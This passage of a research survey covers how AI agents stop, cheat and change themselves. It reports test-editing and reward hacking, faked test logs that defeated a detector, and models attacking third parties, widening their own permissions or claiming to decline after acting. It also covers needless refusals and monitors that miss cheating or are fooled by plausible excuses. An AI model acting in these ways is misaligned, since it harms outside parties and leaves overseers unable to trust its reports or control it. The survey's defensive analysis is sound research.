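| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, repairs | 66% | 54% |
| One submission instead of several | Average of all models, repairs | 38% | 33% |
| Option to flag the task for a person | GPT-5, repairs | 54% | 9% |
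| Option to flag the task for a person | o3, repairs | 49% | 12% |

Hiding the tests brought cheating on the repairs close to zero. This was almost certain, because an agent that can't see a wrong answer is unlikely to produce it. Hiding the tests removes the opportunity to cheat and gives no evidence that the model has become more honest.

Hiding the tests also removes useful feedback. An honest agent can learn from a failing test what to fix, and agents solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks when they couldn't see the tests. Read-only tests restored that performance. They worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing the tests, but didn't stop models that tailored their code to the tests. Allowing several submissions raised the honest pass rate from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate by five points. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent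 a read-only set of tests while it works and keep a hidden set for the final score. If the agent saw its score on the hidden tests after every attempt, it could gradually fit its program to those tests too.

The models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025, so its percentages are a poor guide to current agents. In September 2026, Anthropic published a test based on its own security incidents. It gave models a misconfigured cybersecurity exercise that they could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems, where a 30% rate would be alarming.

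### An exit has to work

To flag a task, the agent submitted a fixed phrase, and the scaffold ended the run immediately. The agents already had instructions to stop if they found a flawed test, but without this option the scaffold kept rejecting their work and prompting them to try again. For GPT-5, being able to end the run accounted for the whole fall from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less when given the same option.

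The exit may work by letting the agent leave before it would have cheated, but it may also change what the agent does from the start. An agent that knows it can report a faulty task might check the tests for contradictions and never look for a way to pass them. Bouke points out that the published rates can't separate these effects, because the benchmark didn't record flags separately.

A rough calculation shows that the fall from 54% to 9% could have different causes. If agents made ten submissions with a constant risk of cheating on each, a total of 54% would mean a risk of about 7.5% per submission. The total would fall to 9% if that risk stayed the same and the agent flagged the task on about three submissions in four, or if the agent never used the flag but its risk of cheating dropped to 0.9% per submission. An operator would need to know which explanation is closer to the truth, because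 leaving early does not restrain an agent that cheats on its first attempt.

An exit can also fail. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's account, which Bouke quotes, the command failed "due to a misconfiguration" and the model "attempted to give up seven more times". It ended up breaking into third parties' systems. Anthropic found the incident only in August, among transcripts that an earlier search had missed, and has studied it less closely than the other three incidents, so it is unclear how much the broken exit contributed. The model still shouldn't have attacked anyone, but a working abort command would probably have ended the run first.

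For this reason, Bouke counts attempts to stop separately from stops that take effect. A record of only final outcomes would suggest that this agent had no inclination to stop, even though it tried eight times. This is the only one of the 22 incident reports in Bouke's audit that shows whether the agent had a way of stopping.

Some scaffolds override a stop by design. Zhang and colleagues ran a rival system, CORAL, on a task to speed up code for a graphics chip. CORAL made its last improvement after 231 million tokens. The agents then repeatedly declared their programs optimal and waited, but CORAL kept resuming their sessions until they had used a billion tokens. In 98% of the final 1,500 sessions, the agents used no tools. This did no harm beyond wasting money, but an agent with a less scrupulous option might have taken it. Operators should test an exit by triggering a stop and checking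 that the run ends, the work is saved and a person is notified.

### Recognising when to stop

Giving an agent a way to stop helps only if the agent recognises when it should use it. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* with FeasiGen, a method that turns solvable tasks into impossible ones. They had three models complete tasks with a fixed list of tools, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. This produced 1,036 tasks. Annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% of those were impossible with the remaining tools.

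The researchers told each model to first assess whether it could do the task, and to reply with a stop message if a necessary tool was missing. The nine models wrongly continued on 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the tasks. Continuing used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping. Larger models were better at stopping in the Qwen3.5 family but not in Llama 3.1, where the 405-billion-parameter model continued more often than the 70-billion-parameter one.

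These errors were mostly less dangerous than they sound. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a model appeared to have completed an impossible task, and in 91 the model had given an answer without calling any of the required tools, perhaps from memory. They report 223 such completions for GPT-5.5 and 678 for Qwen3.5-9B, but these numbers equal the number of tasks on which each model wrongly continued, so they probably include wrong answers. Whether the answers were right or wrong, the models were usually disobeying an instruction to stop by answering, which is much less serious than working around a missing permission.

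Splitting the work between a planning model and an executing model seemed to help a lot. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8% of the tasks, but when it planned and GPT-OSS-120B executed, the rate fell to 2.6%. The planner has to list what a task requires before the executor acts, which makes a missing tool easier to notice. But the researchers tested these pairs only on impossible tasks, so a planner that rejected everything would have scored 0%. The result therefore doesn't show whether the pairs also rejected tasks they could have done.

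*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring both kinds of error. The benchmark contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, and the agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline or query the other. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from an approved 2024 policy document, but in the task where it should stop, the official registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and deciding at random whether to act can't score more than 25%.

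Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, models proceeded correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and stopped correctly on 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. They handled 67% of pairs correctly when the problem was a missing tool, but only 28% when two sources disagreed. They were no better at stopping when a task would change something than when it was only a request for information.

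In the runs where the agent should have stopped, Liu and colleagues found four outcomes:

- 59.9% ended with a clear refusal or question.
- 17.8% ended without the action but also without an explanation, so the user wouldn't know that anything was wrong.
- In 19.7%, the agent went ahead.
- In 2.6%, the agent took the critical action and then reported that it had declined.

The last kind is rare but especially bad, because the user has no reason to look for damage. In a related failure, agents act first and discover the problem afterwards. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 74% of the failures on tasks where a warning sign appeared only along the way, the agent had received the warning and carried on. Each model attempted each task only once, and another model judged the replies, so small differences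 between models mean little.

Such measurements are still uncommon. Bouke found that only 26 of 102 agent-safety evaluations treat a safe stop as a separate outcome, and 58 don't record it.

### Monitoring whole runs

When an agent fails to stop by itself, a monitor can stop it. OpenAI's whole-run monitor for its long-running model pauses a suspicious session instead of ending it. Pausing is better when the alarm is uncertain, because a false alarm then delays the work without losing any of it.

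OpenAI gives no detection rates for the replays it used to test the new safeguards. The model may not have repeated its earlier misbehaviour in them, which makes the before-and-after comparison less exact. The label "low-severity" for the actions that the safeguards missed is also open to question, because an action can be serious even if its outcome is mild. In one case, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, and only a timeout prevented the shutdown.

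Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught its three main security incidents. It says its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably, and the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the incident with Mythos 5, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic already knew what it was looking for in all of these tests.

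Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness with ordinary code. Their monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on programming puzzles. On software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 detected 57% to 65%. In one missed case, the agent had described its wrong behaviour as a way to stay compatible with older versions, and the monitor accepted that explanation. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor, as auto mode does, avoids this problem but misses cases where the reasoning reveals the cheating. Running one monitor with the reasoning and one without it would catch more than either alone.

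Frequent checks also produce false alarms on long tasks. A monitor that reviews a run every ten minutes for three days makes 432 checks. If each check has a 0.1% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless pause is 1 − 0.999^432, or about 35%. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less. It hasn't said how many needless pauses users saw or whether the tuning let more violations through.

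### Training agents to stop

Training can unintentionally discourage an agent from stopping. If a grader gives one point for a pass and nothing for any other result, an agent that honestly reports being blocked earns the same as one that fails, and an agent that cheats with occasional success earns more on average than either. OpenAI lists "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of the Hugging Face incident.

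Rewarding every stop would create the opposite problem. If stopping always earned 0.3 points, an agent with less than a 30% chance of finishing a hard task would earn more on average by giving up. The reward has to depend on whether the task was really blocked, so the trainer needs tasks whose feasibility is already known. Pairs like those in AgentAbstain would work, although Liu and colleagues used theirs only for testing.

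The companies' published results give some support for training but don't isolate the effect of rewarding an agent for stopping. OpenAI trained its long-running model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, but it introduced the monitor at the same time, so it's unclear whether either one explains the absence of serious circumvention afterwards. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Its pre-release tests now also include an exercise with no permitted solution.

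AgentAbstain provides indirect evidence that training choices matter. Newer Claude and Gemini models stopped correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models were better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

### Needless stops against missed ones

How readily an agent should stop depends on how often stopping is right and what each mistake costs. Let π be the share of tasks on which the agent should stop, m the chance that it misses such a case, and n the chance that it stops needlessly on any other task. If these mistakes cost C_m and C_n, the expected cost per task is

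π × m × C_m + (1 − π) × n × C_n

The two top-scoring models on AgentAbstain have nearly the same score but make different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and stopped correctly on 65.4% of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 acted correctly on 76.5% and stopped correctly on 79.0%.

| Model | Missed stops | Tasks wrongly left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 90 |
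| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 223 |

Both columns are upper limits, because some of the missed stops would be silent halts that did no damage and some of the undone tasks would be failures of skill. If the figures are taken at face value, choosing Opus prevents about seven missed stops and leaves 133 more tasks undone. That is worthwhile only if a missed stop does about 20 times as much harm as a needless one. On the benchmark, where the agent should stop half the time, the break-even ratio is about one, so a benchmark score can understate how much useful work a cautious model would leave undone in ordinary use.

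Deleting a customer database does far more harm than asking 20 unnecessary questions, while formatting a report badly does less harm than asking one. The operator therefore shouldn't use the same threshold for asking in everything an agent does. It can let the agent make easily undone edits on its own, and require it to check the whole instruction and ask a person before it cancels a flight.

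## Autonomy against controllability in agents that improve themselves

A rule about when an agent must ask a person helps only while the agent follows it. A self-improving agent can change the notes, skills or code that determine when it asks, and its operator may never have tested the new version. People review fewer of these changes when the agent is freer to make them. How much control the operator loses depends on which parts of itself the agent can change and on who or what checks those changes.

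### The self-improvement loop

Suppose the shop uses an agent to answer complaints, and customers rate its replies. The agent improves by repeating five steps.

1. Try a task: it answers a complaint, and the scaffold records what it did.
2. Judge the result: a rating, a test or another model gives the reply a score.
3. Propose a change: the agent, or a second model, works out from the records what to do differently. It might write a note that customers like refunds.
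4. Keep or reject the change: a check decides whether the changed agent is better than the old one.
5. Repeat, using the changed agent.

Chen and colleagues separate proposing a change from deciding whether to keep it, and they include making no change as an option. The memory rule described earlier stores any strategy that scores well, so it barely has a separate step for deciding what to keep.

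An agent that improves itself might write a note in memory, add a tool or skill, change its workflow (the way models and tools pass work to one another), edit the scaffold's code or update the model's weights. The operator can read a note in a few seconds, but has to test the model again to find out what a change in weights did, because nobody can read that change.

### What a test covers after a change

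A safety test applies to the system that was tested, and a self-improving agent keeps replacing that system. Permissions have the same problem, because an operator grants access to one configuration and the next request may come from another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that installs a software package and can then do anything the package can do, although nobody has changed its permissions. One remedy would tie the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its instructions, model, tools and memory, so that any change cancels them until the agent is reauthorised. An agent that writes a note to memory after every task would then need constant reauthorisation, so a practical version has to distinguish significant changes from trivial ones.

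Even a low error rate in the check adds up over many changes. If each accepted change has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 200 is harmful is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

A self-improving agent may also affect how its own success is measured. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, list tampering with graders and logs among the recurring failures of these systems, which is another reason to prevent the agent from modifying its grader. Some developers change the evaluator deliberately. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes systems that improve agents and their evaluators together, because a fixed test may not stay valid as the agent improves. The concern is reasonable, but a rising score could then reflect either a better agent or an easier test. An agent has even more influence if it can edit the rule for accepting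 changes. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), such an agent can maintain its short-term performance while weakening the effect of later corrections.

Self-improvement doesn't guarantee progress, even when the evaluator stays unchanged. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) presents a formal model in which the measured score rises in every round while the true score falls. Shah and Kathrotia describe a milder practical case, in which unrestricted self-improvement produced the best score on the development tasks but almost no gain on unfamiliar ones. It also more than doubled the tokens used per task.

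### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) recounts that Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite its code only when it could prove the rewrite was useful. Later systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine that Jenny Zhang and four colleagues published in 2025, relied on test results instead of proof.

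The Darwin Gödel Machine kept an archive of coding agents. In each round, it picked an agent from the archive, had it modify its own code, tested the new version on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it still worked. The underlying model's weights never changed. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the agents developed more precise tools for editing files and a step for reviewing their own proposed solutions. Current agents score far higher, but this was early evidence that an agent could make lasting improvements to its own scaffold, the code that surrounds the model.

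Some agents also faked logs showing that tests had passed when none had been run, and then treated those logs as evidence that their code worked. The researchers asked the system to reduce these fabrications and scored it with an automatic detector. Some versions got a perfect score by defeating the detector while the fabrications continued. The archive held every version, so the researchers could trace what had happened, and the sandbox contained the agents throughout.

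### Misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* and looked for it in the four places where agents most often change themselves.

| What changed | System tested | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Unsafe completions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, an unrelated coding agent | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
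| Tools | Agents running on eight models | Unsafe outcomes when reusing their own tools | Not applicable | 65.5% on average |
| Workflow | AFlow, which optimises coding workflows | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

SEAgent trains itself on tasks chosen to address its recent failures. In one study, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before this training, but carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites afterwards. Other self-trained models in the study also became less safe, even when the training data they generated contained nothing explicitly harmful.

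The workflow result came from the optimiser's seemingly harmless choice to generate three answers and combine them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and when the request was for malicious software, the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous.

Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps in models that trained on their own data. In a simulated customer service agent with memory, it stayed stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Regular testing would probably catch a gradual decline, but this agent could have passed a test at round 50 and become unsafe before the next one.

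Simple repairs helped but rarely restored the original level of safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safety score from 59.5% to only 62.75%. The best result came from asking agents to assess outside code before turning it into a tool, which raised Qwen3-235B's refusal rate for malicious code from 7.3% to 69.0%.

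The models date from 2025 or earlier, and some of the tests were small, with only 25 cases for tool reuse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory and tool tests with eleven newer models. In customer service, memories of past successes led ten of the models to act unsafely in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 10% without those memories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never acted unsafely in any of the four memory settings, but in the tool tests it adopted malicious outside code in 86% of cases. Adding a safety reminder reduced that rate to 3%. A model that resists misevolution in one component may therefore be vulnerable in another.

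Comparing an agent's scores before and after it improves itself doesn't prove that self-improvement caused a particular failure, because agents behave differently from one run to the next. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by giving each self-improving agent a twin that could not change itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar and finances, and no attacker took part. The self-improving agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins, but they failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, while their twins failed in none.

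The contrast between 316 and zero exaggerates the danger, because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the self-improving agent failed and its twin stayed safe. In a fairer comparison, across every task the search considered, the self-improving agents failed on safety in 32% of tasks and their twins in 24%. This increase is clear but much smaller, and even these tasks came from a search for failures.

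Changes to tools accounted for 134 of these agents' 316 failures, more than any other kind of change. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, so it exposed them in later tasks that didn't include that request. A monitor that read one model's reasoning caught 71% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe ones. When the agent had changed its tools, the monitor caught only 55% of the harmful outputs, because the danger was inside the tool and the reasoning could look harmless.

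### How agents learn unsafe skills

A skill is a saved procedure that the agent can reuse. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up a project so that it sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard procedure. Much later, someone else asks for the standard setup. The agent follows the saved skill and leaks the files, though neither this user nor the request is malicious.

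To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Blocks of malicious tasks alternated with blocks of related harmless ones, and the agent could update its skills after each block. They then erased everything except the skills and gave the agent a final session of three harmless tasks, so any new harm had to come through the skills. They tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the final session, and 15 caused harm in it.

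In two of the combinations, the average rate of harm in the final session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three, but only to 41.3% after nine. Across the main experiment, replacing the malicious tasks with harmless ones reduced average harm from 13.1% to 1.5%. The paper attributes the risk to skill evolution itself, but this control suggests that most of it came from letting malicious requests shape the skills.

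The proposed fix, SafeEvolve, checks skills twice. When the agent writes a skill, one model marks unsafe parts and another deletes or narrows them, without adding anything. When the agent later looks for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk. It also retires skills that keep contributing to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts an edit only if the skill still works on a set of harmless tasks. These are the results for the final session on one agent, OpenClaw.

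| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, judging usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a rule-based security add-on | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve clearly reduced harm, but it also lowered the agent's usefulness by almost 13 points. The paper's headline claim that usefulness stayed within 0.4 points refers to the earlier learning tasks. The three lowest harm rates amount to six, seven and eight tasks out of 150, which is too close to tell which protection is safest. SecureClaw reduced harm about as much, and the agent was more useful with it than with no protection. The stronger evidence for SafeEvolve is that the agent retrieved far fewer unsafe skills, which might matter over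 a run longer than three tasks.

### A contrary result from Moltbook

Self-modification doesn't always make agents less safe. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. During that time, the agents could rewrite the file that holds their core behavioural instructions. The researchers then tested four models against 30 prompt injection attacks, first with the original file and then with a rewritten one.

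| Model | Successful attacks, original file | Successful attacks, rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

No model became more vulnerable, plausibly because of what the agents read. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 discussed safety and 12 discussed attacks. Agents that read many warnings apparently wrote some of that caution into their instructions. The customer service agent, however, learned to be less cautious from customers who rewarded refunds, so what an agent learns from may matter as much as whether it can change itself.

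The experiment tested only one act of self-modification, because all four models used the same rewritten file, which an agent running MiniMax-M2.1 had produced. Weaker models had barely changed their own files. All the attacks were prompt injections, and the researchers didn't test closed models or examine the notes, code and skills that agents also saved. A difference of one to six attacks out of 30 could also be partly due to chance. The experiment is a good counterexample to the idea that self-modification always erodes safety, but it doesn't show that agents can safely learn from other agents, since a forum full of bad advice might have had the opposite effect.

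### Limits an agent cannot edit

One response is to let agents change their capabilities but not their limits. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, tested this rule on Dispach, software that runs agents and lets them edit their own settings. The idea came from an incident in which a user asked an agent to create a file somewhere it had no permission to write. The agent gave itself permission and created the file, although the user had said nothing about permissions.

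Under the rule, the agent may turn on a tool or schedule a task, but it may not change where it can write, who can contact it or which actions the system blocks. To widen these limits, the owner must edit the settings file directly, because the agent can't tell whether a request in conversation came from the owner or a stranger.

The researchers compared two ways of applying the rule, a written prohibition in the agent's instructions and a check in the settings tool that refused to save any prohibited change. Some test requests named the change. Others gave only a goal, such as making the agent reachable from a laptop on the same wifi, that was quickest to achieve by changing a limit. The researchers based their results on the agent's actions and the settings file rather than on its replies, one of which contradicted the file. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, with 36 requests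 in each cell.

| Protection | Goal-only requests: attempted / saved | Direct requests: attempted / saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 / 8 | 17 / 17 |
| Prohibition that names the settings | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Prohibition that describes the effects | 0 / 0 | 19 / 19 |
| Check when saving | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |

Each of the two written prohibitions worked only on requests phrased in similar terms. Using both together helped but still let through 4 of 36 changes. An evaluator who worded the test requests like the prohibition would have concluded that it worked every time.

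The table also shows that zero violations can mean different things. The model didn't attempt a prohibited change when the prohibition matched the request, but with the check it tried 26 times and failed each time. Across the main experiment's two models and two versions of the check, agents attempted a prohibited change in 65 of 167 cases and saved none. The code guaranteed that none would be saved, but the 65 attempts show that the check was needed. An earlier test of another Dispach safeguard, against hostile web pages, also recorded zero violations, but the agents had attempted none, so the test didn't show whether the safeguard worked.

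The check didn't noticeably stop agents from making legitimate changes. They succeeded in 22 of 35 cases with it and 21 of 36 without it. But the check covers only one tool, so it fails if the agent can edit the settings another way. The experiment also used only 18 different requests. The researchers later found that Dispach had been sending parts of each conversation to the model in the wrong order, which may have affected some of the counts.

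A related proposal is that no self-edit may widen the agent's permissions, though edits that narrow them are fine. If Pₜ is the set of permissions after t edits, the rule is

Pₜ₊₁ ⊆ Pₜ

so the agent can never have a permission that it didn't start with unless a person grants it. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system along these lines, which can tighten its own policy but can't edit the criteria for accepting changes to itself. A small model in this system still improved from 20% to 70% on tasks it hadn't practised, so fixed criteria left plenty of room to learn.

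This rule is hard to enforce. Dispach's check rejects nearly every change to a limit, including changes that narrow it, because the software can't always determine whether a change narrows or widens the limit. A rule about permissions also doesn't cover a coding agent that gains new capabilities by installing a package. A limit on what that package can access, such as a sandbox, would still apply.

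### When a change can go live without a person

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) proposes letting an agent change itself unattended only if the system has kept the old version and someone has measured how reliable the check on new versions is. Otherwise, a person has to approve the change.

The researchers measure a check's reliability by how well it agrees with a trusted one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is more informative than accuracy. If 90% of proposed changes are good, a check that approves everything is 90% accurate but scores 0. In 9 of 37 configurations on the researchers' own company's platform, a model meant to judge the variety of training data gave the same score regardless of the data's balance, without reporting an error. A better judge, tested on airline customer service tasks, scored 0.70, but the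 plausible range was 0.36 to 1.00 because its mistakes came from only a few tasks.

When Wang and Qi restored a saved copy of an agent's instructions, its behaviour returned to normal, but when they had a model write the reversal, the results differed from the original on about 16% more tasks than chance variation would explain. Even a perfect restoration can't reverse what the agent did in the meantime. In the shop, for example, deleting the note about refunds wouldn't bring back the money. The changes Wang and Qi deployed altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation.

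One platform lets edits to instructions, tools and skills go live unattended but requires a person's approval for changes to weights. The tests of this rule covered only edits to instructions. Findings about skills and tools suggest that edits to them need more caution, since a harmful tool can look fine in the agent's reasoning and pass a check that never runs it in a sensitive setting.

### Four positions on autonomy

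The strictest position is that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, published in 2025. They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They point to 1980, when US warning systems falsely reported a Soviet missile attack and people who compared several systems recognised the error. They accept partial autonomy but want to rule out their highest level of autonomy, a system that can write and run new code without constraints set by people. A coding agent in a well-enforced sandbox would arguably fall below that level.

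Others prefer to match the safeguards to the degree of autonomy. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Duan et al., 2026) ranks self-improving systems by how much of the process they control, up to those that revise the improvement mechanism itself. It also distinguishes systems that make lasting changes to that mechanism from systems whose changes demonstrably produce better successors. This distinction is useful to operators because a highly autonomous system may not improve much, in which case the extra risk brings little benefit. However, an assigned level can give false comfort if the agent changes itself after its assessment and moves up a level.

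OpenAI argues for limited deployment under close monitoring because some failures appear only in real work. Its main example is its long-running model. The company discovered the model's misbehaviour during limited internal use and could then add safeguards. The argument depends on the early failures being small and on someone noticing them. OpenAI overlooked agents' unsanctioned messages for weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

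The last position is that good containment makes more autonomy acceptable. For example, Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent work with fewer permission requests. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a more ambitious case, a research agent that edits its own scaffold. The agent has no network access by default, a spending cap and a separate grader, and the operator can roll back every version. An unusually large gain in score triggers a review before the new version goes into use, which is sensible because the gain may come from a flaw in the grader. But two of the graders had exploitable flaws for a full round of improvement before anyone fixed them, which shows that containment depends on how well people build its parts.

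### Is the trade-off inherent?

Whether autonomy conflicts with control depends partly on what autonomy means. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, calls a loop autonomous if it uses "no annotation, verdict, or approval added by a human while the loop runs". By this definition, a person's veto during the loop is incompatible with full autonomy. But the definition allows people to fix tasks, checks and outside evaluators before the loop starts, so an agent can be fully autonomous in Jiang's sense and still have limits it can't cross. Jiang leaves open whether autonomy and control conflict in any deeper way.

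The experiments suggest that the trade-off between autonomy and controllability depends heavily on design. Dispach's check eliminated prohibited changes without measurably reducing legitimate ones, and SecureClaw reduced harm while the agent completed more of its work. Das and colleagues also conclude that agents can become more capable through self-improvement without becoming less safe, though their own agents did become less safe as they gained capability.

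Some conflict between autonomy and controllability seems unavoidable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that if an agent can propose any program as its successor, including programs that refer to the check itself, no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Hiding the check from the agent or adding randomness doesn't help. A developer who wants to exclude every harmful change therefore has to reject some good ones or restrict the kinds of change the agent can propose. Because the proof assumes the agent can propose any program, it doesn't establish how much usefulness a practical system has to give up. If the agent can only choose from a short list of permitted settings, the loss may be close to zero.

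Limits fixed in advance also cover only dangers that somebody foresaw. A person who reviews changes as they happen can reject one that no rule mentions, although the earlier evidence on approval fatigue suggests that people review badly when they face hundreds of changes. A veto is therefore most useful for a few decisions, such as changes to the agent's weights, its limits or the way it judges success. For a change to a note or a skill, a saved copy and a tested check usually offer more protection than another approval request, provided the agent can't spend money or delete data before someone notices a mistake.
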